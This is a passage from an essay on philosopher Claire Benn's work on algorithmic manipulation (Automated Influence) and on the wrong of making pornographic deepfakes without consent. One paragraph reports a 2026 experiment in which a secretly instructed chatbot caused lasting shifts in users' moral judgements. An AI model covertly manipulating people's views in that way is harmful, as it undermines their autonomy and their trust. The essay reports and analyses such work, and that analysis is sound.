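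In the paper, Benn and Lazar argue that stochastic manipulation does not gravely wrong individuals, even the ones it works on. Suppose a campaign sends a manipulative message to 1,000 people, expecting to sway one. If it wrongs that person as badly as a manipulator who was almost certain to succeed, and a failed attempt is nearly as wrong as a successful one, then the campaign wrongs the other 999 almost as badly, which is absurd. Benn and Lazar reject the first assumption and conclude that a low chance of success makes the wrong less serious. One could instead reject the second, since many people think that a reckless driver who kills a child has done something much worse than one who gets home safely.

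Manipulation can also do damage when it fails. The paper uses the example of Cylons, robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that look exactly like humans and that an enemy can reprogram at any time. If you suspected that some of your fellow citizens were Cylons, you would find it hard to debate any of them in good faith. People who believe that algorithms control their opponents are in a similar position, and only the companies know how far that belief is true.

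The evidence on individual effects came from advertising, and chatbots may be different. In the 2026 experiment, a secretly instructed chatbot produced lasting shifts in moral judgement, which suggests that some individuals now have the stronger complaint that the paper thought was rare. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot dialogues, points out that steering someone away from a considered choice can be good for the population but still paternalistic towards that person, and a purely structural assessment would miss this.

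### The crisis of legitimacy

According to Benn and Lazar, all three objections lead to the same problem. Automated Influence gives companies a new kind of power over people. Because the companies are private, they can justify that power only by pointing to their users' consent, so the power is illegitimate if that consent is worthless.

One could reply that the companies also operate under laws passed by elected parliaments. The paper would presumably answer that lawmakers cannot properly supervise systems they cannot inspect.

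The obvious remedies tend to make things worse. Surveillance, unequal bargains and polluted public debate are collective action problems: everyone would benefit from common rules, but nobody can establish them alone. The usual solution is a central authority, but a large platform that polices everyone else's use of people's data becomes more powerful. If platforms promote accurate content over engaging content, a handful of companies decide what counts as accurate. Benn and Lazar are even more reluctant to give this power to governments, because states already have so much power over people. They also doubt that breaking up the largest companies would help, since only large companies can currently enforce common standards.

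The paper ends at what it calls an impasse. It asks researchers in AI ethics to spend less time on wrongs to individuals and more on how societies should distribute power, and it asks political philosophers to find new ways for people to govern their digital lives together. It also sets aside discrimination against marginalised groups, a large omission in a paper about structures.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues have since proposed a possible solution in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*. They suggest that AI agents could match people with content while respecting their privacy and autonomy better than current systems do. Whether this would spread power more widely depends on who runs the agents. If the same few companies run them, users will get a better service, but the problem of legitimacy will remain.

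### Replies and rival accounts

In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) borrows Benn and Lazar's definition of Automated Influence and attacks what White calls the control argument, which holds that apps seize people's attention in a way they cannot resist. Benn and Lazar do not hold that view and describe talk of "remote control" as an exaggeration, so White's paper is closer to supporting them than to rebutting them. White also agrees with them that targeted adverts mostly fail, citing a 2009 study in which about 8 per cent of users made 85 per cent of the clicks. This support is only partly independent, because both papers rely on the same book by Tim Hwang.

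White's own proposal builds on stochastic manipulation and C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure replaces a richer value and people stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring only about steps. White argues that a few dominant platforms can narrow a whole society's ideas of success or friendship in the same way, even if hardly anyone clicks on the adverts. The experimental support is modest. In one study, people who had learned to associate a colour with money were later slower at a task when that colour appeared, but White admits that such conditions are unlike ordinary life online.

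Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that platforms wrong their users as individuals, a conclusion Benn and Lazar would resist, though Graff does not discuss them. On this view, it is wrong to put people's autonomy at predictable and avoidable risk. This is so even if nobody intends manipulation and there is no proof that a particular user lost autonomy, just as exposing people to asbestos is wrong whether or not they get cancer. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, also focuses on the individual, arguing that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do.

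Graff's main example is Alice, who wants to spend her evenings learning French. An algorithm has learned that she clicks on adverts for nights out when she feels insecure, so in the evenings it shows her photos of her friends at parties, followed by adverts for concert tickets. One concert does her no harm, but if this happens whenever she logs in, she may never learn French and may come to feel that her life is not really her own. Graff uses the example to illustrate a risk and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work.

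Benn and Lazar consider repeated adverts in a footnote, where they say that seeing the same advert many times is not like rolling a die until it lands on six, because the exposures are not independent. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the adverts must work eventually, but it does not address Alice's problem, which is the pattern that forms when they do work. Benn's paper with Bales on Scrooge gives her a reason to take this pattern seriously, because a thousand small nudges aimed at one person could, like Scrooge's refusals, be objectionable only as a series. Benn and Lazar say little about this case, which falls between the single advert and the whole population.

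## Cambridge and the argument about deepfakes, to 2026

Benn was back in Cambridge by the academic year 2023–24, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) launched its MPhil in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms. In April 2024 a student in the first cohort praised "Claire" on the university's page for applicants as a lecturer, supervisor and course leader. According to the Faraday Institute, another Cambridge research centre, she developed the course as well as leading it. CFI's *Claire Benn* page gives her title as Assistant Professor, but by 2026 the *People* page of its parent body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, listed her as Associate Professor and director of the MPhil.

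The course takes nine months, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* page. Students take one core module and at least four electives, but most of their work goes into two research essays and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words, on any topics within the course's scope. They also hold debates and act out international negotiations over AI. The student who praised Benn warned applicants in 2024 that the course taught little law, because governments were still writing it. The course now covers the EU AI Act, the geopolitics of AI, the moral status of AI systems and catastrophic risks from AI. Benn does not give her own view on those risks in her profiles, CV or paper on deepfakes.

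Hobson concluded from the podcast conversation with Benn that ethics and technological development belong together. Benn's approach to AI ethics has two halves, and her paper on deepfakes belongs mainly to the first, which starts with technology and draws lessons for moral theory. The paper uses a puzzle about new software to work out what claims people have over pictures of themselves, and offers little direct advice to the people who build the software.

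### A question from 2015

Benn's CV shows that she was working on this puzzle before the word "deepfake" existed. In 2015 she gave a talk in Ohio on what is wrong with virtual sexual images of children, and she spoke on related questions in Jerusalem in 2016 and Munich in 2018. She also submitted a paper on doctored images of this kind to the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, which asked for revisions in May 2018. She sent them that October.

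In a 2019 book chapter, she argued that digital photography changes what counts as an image, as an image of a child, and as a sexual image. A digital photograph is only data. It looks different on high-resolution and low-resolution screens, and there is no more reason to call one version the original than the other.

In 2017, the online magazine *Motherboard* reported on a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who put the faces of famous actresses onto the bodies of pornographic performers. The username gave the technique its name, and a deepfake is now an image or video of a real person altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99 per cent of those used women's faces, though most public discussion has been about fake footage of politicians.

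### The complaint against making the image

In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (2025), Benn asks what complaint a person depicted in a pornographic deepfake has against its maker. The complaint has to hold even if the maker never shows the image to anyone.

Most earlier objections held that looking at these images may corrupt the viewer, encourage sexual violence or help to keep women in an inferior position. Rae Langton, who co-supervised Benn's doctorate, is one of the philosophers who made the last of these arguments about pornography in general. Benn is sympathetic to many arguments of this kind and rejects none of them, but they depend on claims about what pornography causes, which are hard to establish. They also leave out the person in the picture. Benn wants to show that the maker wrongs that person, meaning that he breaches a claim the person holds, whether or not any harm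 follows.

This is difficult because the usual complaint about pornographic photographs is that making them can involve abuse. Nobody has to abuse the person in a deepfake, or even meet them. Benn replies that abuse cannot be the whole explanation even for real photographs, because many countries ban some sexual photographs of children that do not record an act of abuse. If something else is wrong with those photographs, it may be wrong with deepfakes too. Her argument runs as follows:

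1. Making a pornographic photograph of someone requires that person's consent, even if they consented to whatever the photograph shows.
2. A photograph can be "of" someone in two ways: the person may be identifiable in it, or may have a material connection to it.
3. Both links can survive when someone alters the photograph.
4. An ordinary photograph becomes pornography when someone adds sexual material to it.
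5. So making a pornographic deepfake of someone requires their consent, and making it without consent wrongs them.

Benn first separates the ethics of an act from the ethics of a picture of it. A witness may testify in a British court, but photographing the witness there is illegal. It can also be permissible to photograph wrongful acts, such as war crimes and police violence. Her main example is a couple whose host has hidden a camera in their holiday flat. They consented to sex but not to the recording, so the host wrongs them even though they did nothing wrong.

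### Why defamation and privacy fall short

Someone could accept that the host wrongs the couple but say that he does so by invading their privacy, and that consent matters only for this reason. For deepfakes, one could also appeal to defamation, since the image conveys something false about someone. Benn takes both ideas from the philosopher Philip Brey and tests them on images of children, where nearly everyone agrees that the image is wrong.

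On Brey's account, a lie is defamatory only if it damages a person's reputation by making them look depraved or ridiculous. A child who appears to be the victim of abuse looks neither depraved nor ridiculous. People might mock the child anyway, but then the objection would disappear once they learned to treat victims better. The same reply works for adults, because you could object to a deepfake of you having sex even if nobody around you disapproved of that kind of sex.

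The privacy objection is stronger, since pornography usually shows something private, but Benn argues that a deepfake may only appear to reduce your privacy. If the maker starts from a holiday photo that you posted publicly, the photo reveals nothing intimate, and neither does the finished image, because the body or the act in it is not yours. She adds that a loss of privacy is a violation only when it happens without consent, since people willingly let friends and lovers into their private lives. The privacy objection therefore still depends on consent.

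The reply about defamation is convincing, but the one about privacy is incomplete. People need your consent to borrow your car, to operate on you and to read your diary, and the requirement protects something different in each case. The fact that consent matters to privacy does not show that consent is the more basic idea. Benn still has to explain what about a picture of you gives you a say over it.

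### Two ways for a picture to be of you

Identifiability is the more obvious link. American law on sexual images of children relies on it, and covers altered images if someone could recognise the child by their face, their likeness or a feature such as a unique birthmark. Benn finds this test narrow and subjective, since few birthmarks are unique and some features are familiar only to people who know the person well. But nearly all pornographic deepfakes meet it, since there would be little point in making one of a celebrity whom nobody could recognise. Benn says she could stop here, because the argument already covers almost every actual case.

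Benn also wants to defend people whom nobody could recognise in the final image. They have what she calls a material connection to it, the causal link between a person and a photograph of that person. The idea comes from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who distinguished signs that resemble things from signs that have a real connection to them, as smoke has to fire. Susan Sontag thought most people would rather have a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare than another fine portrait by Holbein. Even a blurred photograph of you, or one that shows only your feet, is still a photograph of you.

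The Shakespeare example explains why people treasure photographs, but it is weaker evidence that people have claims over photographs of themselves. A lock of Shakespeare's hair would be precious for the same reason, and it would not follow that anyone who used it needed his permission. The blurred photograph is better evidence, because many people would be angry to find an intimate photograph of themselves online even if nobody else could tell who it was. But part of that anger may be about privacy, which does not help explain what is wrong with deepfakes.

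Benn then argues that altering a photograph does not break the link. Photographers have always altered their work. From the 1850s, some combined several negatives into one picture because a single exposure could not capture both the sky and the subject, and Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. Phones can now apply a filter before the picture is taken, so no unaltered original exists. An intimate photograph of someone still requires their consent if a filter is added. Benn concludes that no line between photographs and altered images is sharp enough for consent to matter only on one side.

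Taking an innocent holiday snap doesn't require sexual consent. To explain how later use of the picture can require it, Benn relies on Michael Rea's definition of pornography, on which an image is pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to treat it as such. Rea noticed that the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography in *Life* magazine but would have been in *Hustler*. Benn argues that when someone moves your picture into a pornographic setting, or adds sexual material to it, they make pornography of you and need your consent for that, whatever you agreed to before.

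### Hard cases

The two links can come apart, and Benn discusses several cases where they do, some of which came from the journal's reviewers.

| Case | Does it look like the person? | Material connection? | Benn's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred photograph of you | No | Yes | Your consent is needed |
| An ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Churchill | Yes | No | It does not depict Churchill, and likeness alone may not be enough |
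| The identical twin of a pornographic performer | Yes | No | The twin's objection is understandable, but so is the performer's reply that nobody photographed the twin |
| A photographer whose pictures of playrooms become backgrounds in abusive images | No | Yes, as their maker | The photographer could reasonably object; left open |
| A handprint you left in wet paint, used in a pornographic image | No | Yes | You might reasonably object; left open |
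| One pixel of your photograph, used to set a skin colour | No | Barely | The link is perhaps too weak |

The photographer and the handprint are difficult cases for Benn because they suggest that causal links are too common. If every trace you leave gives you a say over its use, you have a say over a great many things. Benn replies that people might well object in such cases, for example if the handprint became the emblem of a racist terrorist group. That would be horrifying, but people can be horrified by things that do not wrong them. She sets these cases aside and limits her claim to people who appear in a photograph.

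She also suggests that, where there is a material connection, your claim gets stronger the more the image resembles you. This resolves the pixel case, but it also implies that the couple in the holiday flat have a weaker claim if the camera missed their faces, which many people will find hard to believe. She could answer that the host also violates their privacy, but then her account would rely partly on privacy after all.

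Generative models make the question of where the link breaks much more important. Systems such as DALL-E and Sora are trained on enormous numbers of pictures, including many photographs of real people. If someone uses such a system to make a recognisable pornographic image of a real person, Benn's argument applies as before. But if the link between a photograph and a model's output never breaks, everyone whose photograph was used to train the model could object to any pornography it makes, including pictures of people who do not exist. Benn raises this possibility in a footnote but leaves the question open.

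Her paper with Lazar compares one person's data to a single piece of a jigsaw, which suggests an answer. One photograph among billions contributes about as little to a generated image as the pixel does, so she has good reason to say that the link has broken. People may still have a complaint about companies that train models on their photographs without asking, but they would share it with everyone else, and it would not be the personal complaint that the paper defends.

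She is less consistent about pictures made without a photograph, such as a computer drawing meant to look like a particular person. In a footnote she declines to settle this case, but by the end of the paper she says her argument can explain why such pictures are objectionable. If so, likeness and intention are enough without a material connection, and a pencil sketch would need consent too.

In 2020, Carl Öhman asked why it seems wrong to make a pornographic deepfake for private use but not to have a sexual fantasy about the same person. The material connection gives Benn a good answer, because the deepfake uses that person's photograph and the fantasy does not. But the pencil sketch does not use a photograph either, so if it needs consent, she has to find some other difference between it and the fantasy, perhaps that a sketch exists outside the artist's head.

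### Website terms and children

Most people have clicked "accept" on terms that give websites broad rights over their pictures. Benn considers whether they have agreed to anything a company might do with those pictures, including making pornography. She first answers that such clicks are hardly consent, because users do not know what they are agreeing to and often cannot do without the service. She and Lazar had already raised this doubt.

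Her other answer would hold even if the terms were clear and the service easy to avoid. Consent to sex and to sexual images follows stricter rules than other consent. If you are unconscious, someone you have nominated may agree to surgery for you, but nobody may agree for you to sex or to pornography of you. Benn says that you arguably cannot sign away the decision in advance with a "blank cheque" either. The comparison is good but does not quite prove the point, because someone who signs a blank cheque has signed it themselves. She leaves the reasons for these stricter rules to later work.

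The other objection is that her account finds the same fault, a lack of consent, in deepfakes of adults and of children, when those of children seem much worse. Benn replies that children, unlike adults, can never consent, so making such an image of a child always wrongs the child. Parents cannot consent for their children either, though they can agree to invasive medical treatment for them. She adds that adults may have special duties to children, who depend on and trust them, which would make the same kind of wrong more serious. Her argument also allows for further objections to these images based on their effects on other children.

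### Rival accounts

Benn names two earlier attempts to explain what is wrong with making these images. One is Adrienne de Ruiter's *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), which takes a view close to Benn's. De Ruiter argues that deepfakes are distinctively wrong when they use someone's face or voice to portray them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed, because face and voice are closely tied to identity. This gives a kind of reason that Benn's account lacks, but it does not explain what is wrong when nobody could identify the person portrayed.

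The other is *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), in which Regina Rini and Leah Cohen describe several harms, including that a deepfake can force its victim to speak. A woman who learns that a fake video of her is circulating may have to deny it publicly, and so discuss her sex life with strangers when she would rather say nothing. This is a real harm that Benn's argument leaves out. But that harm cannot be what is wrong with a video that stays on its maker's laptop, though Rini and Cohen also object that such videos combine parts of different women into a figure who cannot consent to anything.

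Daniel Story rejects Benn's kind of explanation more directly. In a talk at California State University, Long Beach, announced on CSULB's *AEF* (2023) page, he accepted that using someone's likeness without permission sometimes matters but denied that this is the fundamental problem with spreading deepfakes. In an article published the same year, Story and Ryan Jenkins argued that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, because they have an interest in controlling their relationships with other people. They said that spreading a pornographic deepfake violates that right, while making one and keeping it private is worrying but may not be wrong in itself.

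If a man makes a deepfake of a colleague, watches it alone and deletes it, and she never finds out, her social identity is untouched. He may therefore not have wronged her on Story and Jenkins's account, but he has on Benn's. Most people would probably side with Benn, and her account is the better one for this case. But Story and Jenkins can identify which of the colleague's interests their right protects, whereas Benn mainly argues that the picture is of her and that pornography of a person needs that person's consent. Benn's paper offers little to persuade someone who doubts the second claim.

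Since February 2026 it has also been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without their consent, even if the maker never shares it. The offence comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025, four months before Benn's paper came out. It covers images that appear to show the person, so it matches the part of her argument that rests on identifiability, but it would not help someone who has only a material connection to the image.

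Benn thinks the argument extends beyond pornography. Using someone's face to advertise a product or illustrate a news story about obesity may also require consent, and so may inventing a speech for a politician. The political case is the hardest, because satirists have long invented speeches for politicians without asking, and if every fake speech needed its target's consent, politicians could forbid satire as well as lies. Benn does not say how she would distinguish the two.
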